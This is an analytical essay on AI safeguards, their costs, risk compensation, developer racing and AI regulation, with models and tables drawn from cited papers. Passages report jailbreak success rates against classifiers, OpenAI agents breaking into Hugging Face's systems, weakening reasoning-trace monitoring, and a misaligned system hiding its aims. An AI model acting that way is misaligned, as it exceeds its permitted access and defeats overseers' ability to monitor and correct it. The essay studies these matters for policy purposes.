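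His model for getting companies to act is the cage-free egg campaign. He says ten protesters could persuade a food company to make a pledge because the change cost the company little and still helped the hens. Somebody first had to work out what to ask for, and he expects that to be the larger part of the work in AI, where companies are bigger and better able to ignore protesters. Once a cheap measure exists, he thinks "a little bit of whining" may be enough, with companies remarking that it would be nice to adopt it. He also suggests getting the press to report what each company does, since that affects how employees feel about their employer.

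Karnofsky's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that xAI's chatbot Grok had recently begun calling itself Hitler, and that the press coverage had not stopped the company from operating and hiring. Karnofsky replied that even xAI takes some safety measures, and that a world where the leading companies do more than the rest is still much safer than one where nobody tries.

How much a safeguard helps when only some AI developers adopt it depends on whether the danger is accidents or deliberate misuse. Each developer that adopts a safeguard against accidents reduces its own, whatever the others do. If five developers have equal shares of the market and three adopt a safeguard that prevents half of their accidents, the total falls by 30%. But someone who wants to misuse AI can go to one of the other two, so a safeguard against misuse may achieve little until every developer with a capable enough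 model has it.

Safeguards on private models can still delay attackers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best models with published weights are less than a year behind the best private ones. If all private developers guard a dangerous capability, an attacker may have to wait several months for an unguarded model that has it. Defenders can use those months, but somebody then has to persuade or compel the developers who publish weights to guard it too.

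Karnofsky says that cheap measures improve the situation but don't make it good. He thinks high confidence in safety would require ending the race and making everyone follow the same rules, so he still sees a need for government policy.

### Which developers use them

Bengio and colleagues name three developers that had applied enhanced safeguards to new models by November 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each company's own tests had not ruled out that its model could help someone create biological weapons, so each added measures such as tighter security and real-time monitoring. By then, at least 12 companies had published a safety framework, more than twice as many as a year earlier. A safety framework describes the tests and safeguards a company intends to use as its models improve, so the number of companies with one is weak evidence of how many run a working classifier.

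Anthropic uses its cheaper classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI has a similarly structured system, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a more expensive one examines them. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 descriptions of it, which predate their own paper, so the cascade did not simply spread from Anthropic to its competitors. The two companies may have copied each other, or they may have faced the same costs and found the same way to reduce them.

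Filtering has also spread to some extent. O'Brien and colleagues found that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, among others, had mentioned removing harmful material from their training data. None had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result, so outsiders can't tell from these statements whether any company's filtering is as thorough as that in *Deep Ignorance*.

This evidence supports only part of Karnofsky's argument. Leading companies adopt similar safeguards even when no law names those safeguards. But they began when the safeguards were still fairly expensive, so low cost can't be the main reason they acted, and all three had already told the public that their models might be dangerous. Karnofsky's argument is about the companies that refused at a cost of 23.7% and might agree at 1%. If several of those adopt classifiers over the next year or two, and no new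 law or lawsuit explains it, he will have much better evidence for his argument. The cost of classifiers hardly matters for developers that publish their weights, because users can remove the classifiers. Those developers need something like filtering, and Bengio and colleagues describe the techniques available to them as immature.

### Rules that wait for cheap compliance

Besides paying for safeguards, companies subject to a rule have to keep track of changes in the law, run the required tests, write reports and answer regulators' questions. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, cites an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on such tasks. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much of this work. They generally disagree with each other about how much regulation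 AI needs, but they agree that cheaper compliance would make the disagreement less severe.

Under a proposed "automatability trigger," a legislature passes a rule now, but the rule takes effect only once AI tools have brought the cost of complying with it below a set level. The delay reduces the risk of burdening an industry too early, and it helps small companies because fixed costs take up a larger share of their budgets.

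Suppose complying with a rule would cost a startup $3 million a year, or 15% of its $20 million budget. Of that, $2.4 million is for computer-based work such as testing and reporting, and $0.6 million is for physical security. If AI tools can do the computer-based work for a tenth of the price, the total falls to $840,000, or about 4% of the budget. A rule designed to take effect once compliance costs fall below $1 million a year would then come into force.

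O'Keefe and Frazier expect automation to help only with work done on a computer, so physical security would cost as much as before. They also think the remaining costs will be larger than some enthusiasts expect. Automation mostly reduces the staff time in the safety tax. If a rule requires a classifier that adds 23.7% to computing costs, using an AI system to write the reports doesn't reduce that expense. AI systems might help researchers invent a cheaper classifier, but that saving is separate and less predictable.

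Timing is a more serious difficulty. An AI system that can test another model for weaknesses and defend a company's network may also be able to attack one, so a rule that takes effect only once such systems exist could come after the danger it was meant to prevent. Developers would also have a reason to tell the government that compliance is still expensive. A legislature could address both problems by setting a date when the rule takes effect regardless, but it would then accept some of the risk of acting too early that the trigger was meant to remove.

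O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that using an approved compliance tool properly could count as evidence of compliance. This would give companies a reason to adopt such tools, but the approach depends on the tools being good. If a developer uses its own model to write its safety reports, a flaw in the model may also affect the reports. O'Keefe and Frazier add that regulators would need to automate some of their own work, since otherwise companies could produce reports faster than officials can read them.

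### How far to trust a cheap safeguard

A cheap safeguard is useful only if it works, and the percentage of attempts it blocks can make a weak one sound strong. Bengio and colleagues report that inputs designed to make a model ignore its safeguards have been succeeding less often, but an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If the attempts are independent, each has about a 7% chance of success, so a company could truthfully say that it blocks about 93% of attempts even though about half of the attackers who try ten times succeed.

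A calculation by Sharma and colleagues points the other way. Making a weapon takes many steps, and each requires good instructions. Their most successful tester obtained detailed answers to 60% of the questions. If that were the chance at every step, the chance of getting instructions for all ten steps of a process would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But this also treats the steps as independent, and a jailbreak that works on one question often works on the next, which makes the attacker's chances much better. The search for universal jailbreaks is therefore more informative than the average success rate.

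Neither calculation measures how many attacks a safeguard prevents outside a test. Bengio and colleagues see important gaps in the evidence on real-world effectiveness, partly because developers replace their models so quickly that nobody has time to study safeguards under realistic conditions. They also cite some evidence that getting round safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. A developer that reduces a safeguard's overhead from 23.7% to 1% can measure the saving fairly precisely, but knows much less about how far the safeguard improves safety.

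Some of the cheapest safeguards also depend on the details of one model. A probe is trained to interpret one model's activations, so the developer has to train and test a new probe for the next model. Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers also costs little because the text already exists, but it works only while the text reflects what the model is going to do. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this kind of monitoring had become less reliable with its model GPT-6 Astra.

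Developers therefore have to pay for testing again with each new model. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 1,700 or so hours that people spent attacking Anthropic's successor classifiers would cost about $170,000. That is less than 1% of a year's savings for a service saving $22.7 million a year. A startup that spends $1 million a year on computing would save only $227,000 by switching to the cheaper system, and one round of testing would use up three-quarters of that year's savings.

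## How safety research can raise risk

When a safeguard improves, a developer can run the same system more safely or run a more dangerous system that it would not have risked before. Economists call the second response "risk compensation". In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled most of the benefit. Many later studies of road safety found little or no such effect. The evidence is stronger for NASCAR races, where driving slightly faster can decide who wins.

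Safety research could also raise risk by changing which developer leads. If careful developers adopt a safeguard that slows them down and reckless ones don't, the reckless ones may pull ahead. This can happen only when there are several developers and some are more careful than others, unlike risk compensation, which can happen with a single developer.

### One safeguard and two systems

Suppose a disaster would cost a developer 100 units of money. Its old system earns 3 and has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, so its expected profit is 1. A new system would earn 10 but has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, an expected loss of 5, so the developer deploys the old one.

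Researchers then publish a safeguard that halves each system's risk of disaster. The old system's net value is now 2 and the new one's is 2.5, so the developer switches to the new one. The switch raises the chance of disaster from the original 2% to 7.5%.

A weaker safeguard wouldn't have caused the switch, and a much stronger one would have made the switch harmless.

| Share of the risk removed | Old system nets | New system nets | Developer deploys | Chance of disaster |
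|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −5 | Old | 2% |
| 40% | 1.8 | 1 | Old | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | New | 7.5% |
| 80% | 2.6 | 7 | New | 3% |
| 90% | 2.8 | 8.5 | New | 1.5% |

The developer switches once the safeguard removes about 46% of the risk, but the chance of disaster stays above the original 2% until the safeguard removes about 87%.

If a rule also forbids any system with more than a 2% chance of disaster, the new system is still illegal even with the safeguard that halves risk, so the developer keeps the old one and the chance of disaster falls to 1%. Without the safeguard, the rule would have changed nothing, because the developer was already at 2%. Research and regulation are strong complements here. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the developer will use every improvement to reduce risk. If the safeguard removes 90% of the risk, the developer can legally deploy the new system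 at 1.5%, when the old one would have carried only 0.2%.

The switch makes the developer better off, so if nobody else stood to lose anything, the public would have little reason to object to the higher chance of disaster. But if a disaster would also cost outsiders 400, the switch raises their expected loss from 8 to 30 while the developer gains 1.5. Strict liability for the full 500 would prevent the switch if the developer could pay, since the developer would then expect a net loss of 27.5 from the new system even with the safeguard.

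The developer may also misjudge the safeguard. If it believes the safeguard halves the risk when the safeguard removes only a tenth, it will deploy the new system expecting a 7.5% chance of disaster when the actual chance is 13.5%. Better testing can prevent that mistake. It can also help a developer that wrongly believes its new system has a 5% risk, since learning that the true figure is 15% would make it return to the old system. Research that measures danger therefore seems less likely to backfire than research that reduces it, although a test showing that a system is safer than its developer feared will also encourage deployment.

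### How far a developer is holding back

Developers usually choose from a range of systems. Let $C$ be what a system's capability is worth to the developer, and $S$ the amount of safety knowledge available. A simple assumption is that the chance of avoiding disaster is $e^{-C/S}$, which falls as capability rises and improves with safety knowledge. If the developer would be $k$ units better off with no advanced AI than after a disaster, it chooses $C$ to maximise

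$$(k + C)\,e^{-C/S}$$

The developer keeps adding capability until the next unit raises $k + C$ by the same percentage as it lowers the chance of avoiding disaster. It stops at $C = S - k$, or at zero if safety knowledge is below $k$. The table uses $k = 100$ and compares a developer that can build anything with one that can't get more than 100 units of value out of current technology.

| Safety knowledge | Chance of disaster, no limit on capability | Chance of disaster, capability limited to 100 |
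|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 125 | 18% | 18% |
| 200 | 39% | 39% |
| 400 | 53% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |

If a developer always benefits from more capability, more safety research always means more risk. If there is a limit to how much capability it can use, safety research raises risk at first, because the developer starts using a technology it had avoided altogether, and then lowers risk once the developer has no use for extra capability. Aviation probably followed this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the earliest prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and crashes would kill fewer people. But airlines today would gain little from flying recklessly, so further safety work mostly saves lives.

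The risk a developer accepts also depends on its values. If it regarded having no advanced AI as just as bad as a disaster, $k$ would be zero, and without a limit on capability it would accept a 63% chance of disaster however much safety research others did. These percentages come from a formula chosen for convenience and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe designed a model of competing companies, and the research group Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version of it. In the model, companies trade safety against performance, and the "performance boundary" is the level beyond which more performance costs too much to be worthwhile. A company that was holding back below this level can respond to a safeguard by pushing performance further, but a company already at the boundary can't, so its risk falls.

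Safety research may therefore help most when developers are careless. In the example with two systems, a developer that counted a disaster as a loss of only 20 would deploy the new system from the start, so halving that system's risk would lower the chance of disaster from 15% to 7.5%. The careful developer switches to the new system only after its risk is halved, so its chance of disaster rises from 2% to 7.5%.

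Modeling Cooperation expects risk compensation to cancel some or all of the benefit in many cases, but thinks a net increase in risk is highly unlikely in practice. In its model, total risk rises only with a particular formula for who wins the race and a safeguard that works at every level of performance. The example with two systems also assumes, generously, that the safeguard works on both. If it halved the old system's risk but did nothing for the new one, the developer would stay with the old system and the chance of disaster would fall to 1%. Safeguards that work on only one generation of models are less useful, but for the same reason they are less likely to lead a developer to deploy the next generation.

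*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), applies similar reasoning to two rival states. Each learns more about a technology over time and chooses whether to wait, deploy a safer version, or deploy a more capable version that could cause a disaster for both. Safety improvements can raise the total risk at first, but beyond some level of safety, further improvements always lower it. Bitter enemies reach that level sooner because they need less reassurance before they deploy the more capable version. Even so, enmity never makes the race safer, because it is the reason the states cut corners.

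### The pauses of 2026

How likely safety research is to backfire therefore depends partly on whether AI developers are holding back. For several years there was little sign that they were, but in 2026 two leading developers paused some of their work without a legal order.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards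 in place.

That condition makes risk compensation a practical question, because a researcher who gives OpenAI a better safeguard may lead it to resume training sooner. Safeguards are meant to allow this, and the result is good if the safeguard works and the remaining risk is worth taking. It is bad if OpenAI overestimates the safeguard, or if most of the remaining risk falls on people who had no say in the decision.

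The pauses are also evidence that safety findings can have an effect without a regulator enforcing them. But the pauses were short and followed embarrassing failures, and the companies decided when to end them.

### What competition does to a safety gain

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a safety improvement developers would undo by racing. It models three AI companies that divide their computing power among serving customers, safety, and capabilities research. In the model, a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three, but developing faster improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize.

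Delay is useful in this model because it gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability. A racing company will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, the sum of the danger over the whole period, by at least

$$N r + \kappa\,(N-1)\,\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of companies and $r$ is their monthly discount rate. $\kappa$ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of what the companies are competing for. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25%, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so each company demands a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points for a month's delay. If they all had to slow down together, no company would fall behind the others, and a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

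In the baseline scenario, the racing companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint profits would lengthen that period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

Gan then makes safety research in the model 25% more productive. The racing companies respond by moving computing power into capability research, raising its share from 50% to 61%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if the companies had kept to the same speed. This risk compensation cancels about a quarter of the gain, and up to about a third when the improvement in safety research is larger.

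The same figures show that rules don't always make safety research more valuable. Under the common rule, the more productive research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point, from 5.8% to 4.9%. Among racing companies, it lowers the chance by about nine points. By that measure, the rule and the research are substitutes, because the rule has already removed most of the danger that research could have reduced. The example with two systems had the opposite result because its rule only stopped the developer from switching.

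The common rule is extreme, though, because it limits capability research to 0.06% of computing power, compared with 50% when companies race. If the rule could delay progress by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%, leaving much more risk for safety research to reduce.

The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as illustrative. Racing matters less when the starting risk is 25%. A common rule then lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the baseline. The model also holds each company's safety spending fixed and assumes that the danger ends with the period it covers. Still, it provides some evidence that audits that leave each company free to choose its speed, such as those in September's White House Accord, can reduce risk without slowing the race.

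### Careful developers and reckless ones

The uneven-adoption argument is more pessimistic about research. The 2026 forum essay *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* rests it on four premises:

1. Developers with more capable systems improve them faster.
2. Careful developers improve their systems more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
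4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, careful developers adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers propose.

The author concludes from these that strong research with weak policy is worse than weak research with weak policy. With little outside research, careful developers add only their own most useful safeguards and fall slightly behind, so luck or a breakthrough can still put them in front. When research keeps identifying more safeguards, they add those too and fall too far behind to recover.

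Premise 1 is plausible because better models help with AI research and attract investors. But the author acknowledges that the leading developers' systems are still similar in capability, even though the developers differ in caution. Followers can also copy leaders, and models with published weights have stayed fairly close behind the best private ones, so early leads have not yet grown too large to close. And if a careful developer were ahead, the same advantages would help it.

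The author thinks premise 2 is probably the weakest. It holds for some safeguards more than others. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a safeguard that takes 1% of a developer's research computing slows its research by 0.5%, or about two days a year. An ordinary technical setback could easily cause a longer delay. A safeguard that takes 23.7% delays research by more than six weeks a year. Failed tests can cause even longer delays, because engineers have to trace the fault and retrain the model.

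The essay acknowledges that research may make testing cheap enough not to slow careful developers significantly. Research could even speed them up. If a careful developer already runs an expensive safeguard and its reckless competitor runs none, research that makes the safeguard cheaper speeds up the careful one. The falling cost of Anthropic's classifiers is an example. The essay's argument is therefore stronger against research that adds to what a careful developer feels obliged to do than against research that makes those obligations cheaper to meet.

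Caution can affect revenue as well as speed. A dispute with the Department of Defense led to Anthropic's designation as a "supply chain risk", which stops federal contractors from using its products. But businesses worried about leaked data might prefer a careful supplier, and investors might avoid a company that could suffer a public disaster. The author doubts that investors think this way, because if they did, they would be funding safety research and pressing for rules. A reckless developer might also have to undo months of work after a serious failure, but a misaligned system could hide its aims until it was too late for a failure to slow the developer down.

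Premise 3 seems right for two developers in the same position, but a developer's position also affects how much risk it takes. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a competitor that is far behind gives up, while one slightly behind a bitter rival takes large risks because cutting corners might still let it win. Catching up can make the second competitor less dangerous.

If premise 3 is true, one possible remedy is to help the more careful developer. Jensen and colleagues found that whether this works depends on how much more careful that developer is. They measured carefulness by how expensive a developer believes safety to be, and simulated the effect of giving one developer cheaper computing power. Helping a much more careful developer usually made a disaster less likely, but helping one that was only somewhat more careful often made it more likely. A developer can spend part of a small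 subsidy on performance and so make its system more dangerous. With a large enough subsidy, it no longer has to worry about competitors and can spend heavily on safety. A funder who gives an exclusive safeguard to a slightly more careful company might also make a disaster more likely, so publishing the safeguard may be wiser.

Premise 4 is partly true, since safeguards have spread among the leading developers without enforcement, but unevenly. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly similar to its own within months of its first version. The forum essay concedes that even the worst developers, if they adopt a little of the research, could end up safer than the typical developer would have been without it.

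### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer blaming competition for weakening a safety commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

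Anthropic explains the reasoning in the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic says this has not happened yet. The argument is close to the forum essay's, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in not pausing.

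Gan's model gives some reason to doubt that pausing alone would make matters worse. When one of three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to such research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. However, the model doesn't include the loss of influence that Anthropic fears, and the competitors might speed up instead if the commercial prize were smaller.

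Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but kept its protections against chemical and biological weapons, including the classifiers. It introduced these protections in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost, and it commits to maintaining or improving them whatever its competitors do. The promise to pause had no upper limit on its cost, and no single company could have achieved some of the safeguards that might have ended a pause. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that it is "currently not possible" to secure a model against the most capable state hackers. Competition therefore seems to have led Anthropic to drop the expensive commitment and keep the affordable safeguards, as one would expect if the size of the safety tax matters.

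Anthropic also gives a technical reason. It had hoped that a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, and slower laboratory studies did not clearly show that the risk was high. By the time those studies ended, more powerful models had appeared. Better evaluations might therefore have strengthened the case for regulation, and advocates can hardly make up for the lack of them by lobbying more.

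Some commitments in the revised policy still depend on competitors. Anthropic says it will try to follow its stricter recommendations for the whole industry where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If Anthropic is sincere, a binding rule would lead it to take more safety precautions, as well as its less careful competitors.

### People in an artificial race

Companies' explanations of their own conduct are hard to test, so some researchers have studied volunteers in an artificial race instead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them to play rival companies, and analysed data from 338 participants.

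In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so the average race lasted nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

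The game's rules imply these average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round of a nine-round race:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the lowest risk, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At the higher risks, a player earns more by matching the rival's choice, and two Safe players earn much more than two Unsafe ones. Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe rounds. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe in a single round would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, even in the group with the highest maximum risk. That may be one reason people chose Unsafe so often in every group.

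The researchers found no significant difference in how careful players were when the maximum risk was 90% compared with 60%, although they had predicted more care at 90%. A separate measure of each player's willingness to take risks also did not predict their choices.

The more interesting results came from unplanned analyses. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often. This finding is prominent in the paper's title, but the evidence for it is weaker. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

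If companies behave like these players, the division into careful and reckless developers may not last, because a careful developer that sees a competitor cutting corners may start to do the same. The forum essay assumes that the leaders' values protect careful developers from this pressure. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that, but it can't show how a safeguard changes a race, because no group received one. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could harm both competitors and everyone else. Volunteers playing for small sums may also behave differently from executives who have boards, regulators and reputations to consider.

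### When a weak rule lowers safety

The critics propose more regulation, but a rule can also reduce the effort companies put into safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both can make the product safer, customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. If a regulator sets a minimum safety level for the specialist alone, the developer can cut its own safety spending because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference.

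A small example uses the paper's formulas but splits the revenue equally, whereas in the paper the companies negotiate the split. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 2 units of revenue, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer nets | Specialist nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
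| Finished product must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Finished product must reach 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Developer must add 0.6 and finished product must reach 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A legal minimum safety level of 0.9 makes the product less safe, even though the companies would reach 1.0 with no rule. Without the minimum, the developer has to invest because the specialist would never choose to add more than 0.5. Once the law guarantees 0.9, the developer no longer has to add anything.

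Free safety research could have a similar effect. A developer that expects universities and charities to supply a safeguard has less reason to pay for its own, so some of the outside work replaces research the developer would otherwise have done.

In the example, a minimum of 1.2 improves safety even if it applies only to the finished product. The developer then contributes just enough to keep the specialist in business, and the specialist earns nothing. Requirements on both companies produce the same level of safety and leave both better off than with no rule. Each was willing to invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the law ensures that both do.

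## What makes a safety standard concrete

Safety in that example was a single number, so a legislature could require 1.2. Nobody can measure a real AI system's safety on one scale, so legislators have to choose how much detail to put in the law. A broad duty requires developers to take reasonable care and leaves a court or an agency to decide what that means. A process duty requires particular steps, such as publishing a safety framework and following it. A performance duty specifies a test, the result a system must achieve, and how often the test may be wrong.

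### One requirement written three ways

Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. A broad standard needs only one sentence: developers must take reasonable care to prevent their models from giving such help. Legislators need almost no technical knowledge to write it. A jury needs that knowledge later, when it has to decide whether a developer should have used a particular safeguard, given what it cost and how well it worked. Until then, developers have to guess what will be enough. But the standard never goes out of date, because it requires more care as safeguards get cheaper.

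A process version might require developers to publish how they test for this ability, which results would lead them to add safeguards, and what those safeguards would be, and then to follow what they published. The drafters have to understand the work well enough to name useful steps. An inspector needs less expertise, because checking whether a company followed its own document doesn't require judging whether the tests are good. This also means that a developer can comply fully with a weak document.

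A performance standard could require independent testers, before a model's release, to make 30,000 attempts to get answers to a secret list of questions about making biological weapons. The developer could release the model only if no attempt succeeds and the safeguards block no more than one in 1,000 ordinary questions.

The numbers are invented to illustrate what a drafter has to settle. If a model's true failure rate is one in 10,000, its chance of passing is $0.9999^{30{,}000}$, or about 5%. A model ten times safer will still fail about a quarter of the time, so a stricter test also blocks more models that deserve to pass. These calculations assume the attempts are independent, which they won't be if one jailbreak works on many questions. A test this large is feasible, since testers made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's latest classifiers.

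Justifying the threshold is harder. If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker whose software makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much one answer helps and how many people are trying, and nobody has good figures for either.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why such tests are easier to write for simpler systems. A program that predicts which borrowers will default has an obvious target, a limited range of inputs, and past cases with known outcomes, so two evaluators with the same data should get the same result. A general-purpose model learns to fill in missing words and can then do thousands of other things, and its benchmark scores often have little to do with how it performs in use. Wang and colleagues therefore want regulators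 to focus on particular uses and their effects.

A rule about biological weapons is only partly concrete, because it names a specific harm but must still cover an unlimited range of inputs. Rules like this work best where someone already supervises the use, as banking regulators supervise lending, but nobody supervises the people who would ask a chatbot for help with a weapon.

Critics of performance duties also worry about writing immature methods into law, and recent history supports them. In early 2025, Anthropic used separate classifiers for requests and answers, but it later found that one classifier reading both was more robust. If a law passed in early 2025 had required separate classifiers, developers would have had to keep using them. A law requiring developers of published models to use "unlearning", which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, would have been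 worse. Bengio and colleagues report that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

Both laws would have prescribed the method. A rule about results lets the developer choose the method and combine several imperfect safeguards, an approach Bengio and colleagues call defence-in-depth. But tests also become outdated, as Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge did once its models passed them. It therefore seems sensible for the statute to set the aim and for an agency to revise the test.

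### Where existing laws fall

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. This threshold is precise, but it is a test for which developers have extra duties and doesn't specify how safe their models have to be.

Wang and colleagues accept that such figures are easy to measure but consider them poor proxies for harm. The figures also go out of date quickly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the main run. He would regulate the company instead of the model. This is nearly the opposite of regulating uses, although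 he starts from the same complaint as Wang and colleagues.

The extra duties are mostly about process. Developers must test their models with up-to-date methods, and assess and reduce the risks to the public. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show compliance. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider, including one that covers chemical and biological weapons. Each signatory writes a safety framework, defines levels of risk in measurable terms, and decides in advance which risks it would accept, so each company sets its own performance standard.

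California's S.B. 53 similarly requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the official digest at the start of SB 813, a later California law. The developer must explain how its framework incorporates national and international standards and best practices, but can choose how far to follow them. A company could therefore comply without adding any protections against biological misuse if its framework set a very high threshold for adding them.

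The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), for example, added a broad duty to the AI Act. It bans AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble lists examples, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its outputs. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A better filter can therefore raise the legal requirement without new legislation, much as a cheaper safeguard does in a negligence case.

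SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", private auditors with proven expertise in AI risk (signed text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they would use. Performance tests could develop this way, but the law imposes no safety duty on developers and doesn't require them to take the tests. The statute's deadline for the criteria is January 2028, but the governor has since ordered the agency to publish them by 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. He also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on whether these organisations should verify leading developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

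The agency has to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. This risks capture, where the companies a standard is supposed to restrain end up writing it, but leaving them out would deprive the agency of much of the available expertise. Including competitors gives some protection, because each has a reason to object if another proposes a test that only its own product can pass. But they all benefit from an easy test, and established companies may also like an expensive one that keeps out startups.

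If independent researchers have published a safeguard's cost and success rate, an official can tell when an engineer is exaggerating how hard it is to implement. Funding that research may do more to prevent regulatory capture than adding another seat for a safety expert who has no figures to cite.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The AI Act also imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which are either stand-alone, such as programs for recruitment or credit scoring, or parts of products such as toys and medical devices. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for systems in products. The amending regulation, which came into force six days before the first of these dates, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products. It didn't postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

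The high-risk duties are broad. For example, a system has to be accurate and robust. The details were supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, but these standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes them as a way of translating the law into concrete processes and workflows. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it has met the corresponding legal requirement. Following the Code of Practice doesn't give a company this presumption.

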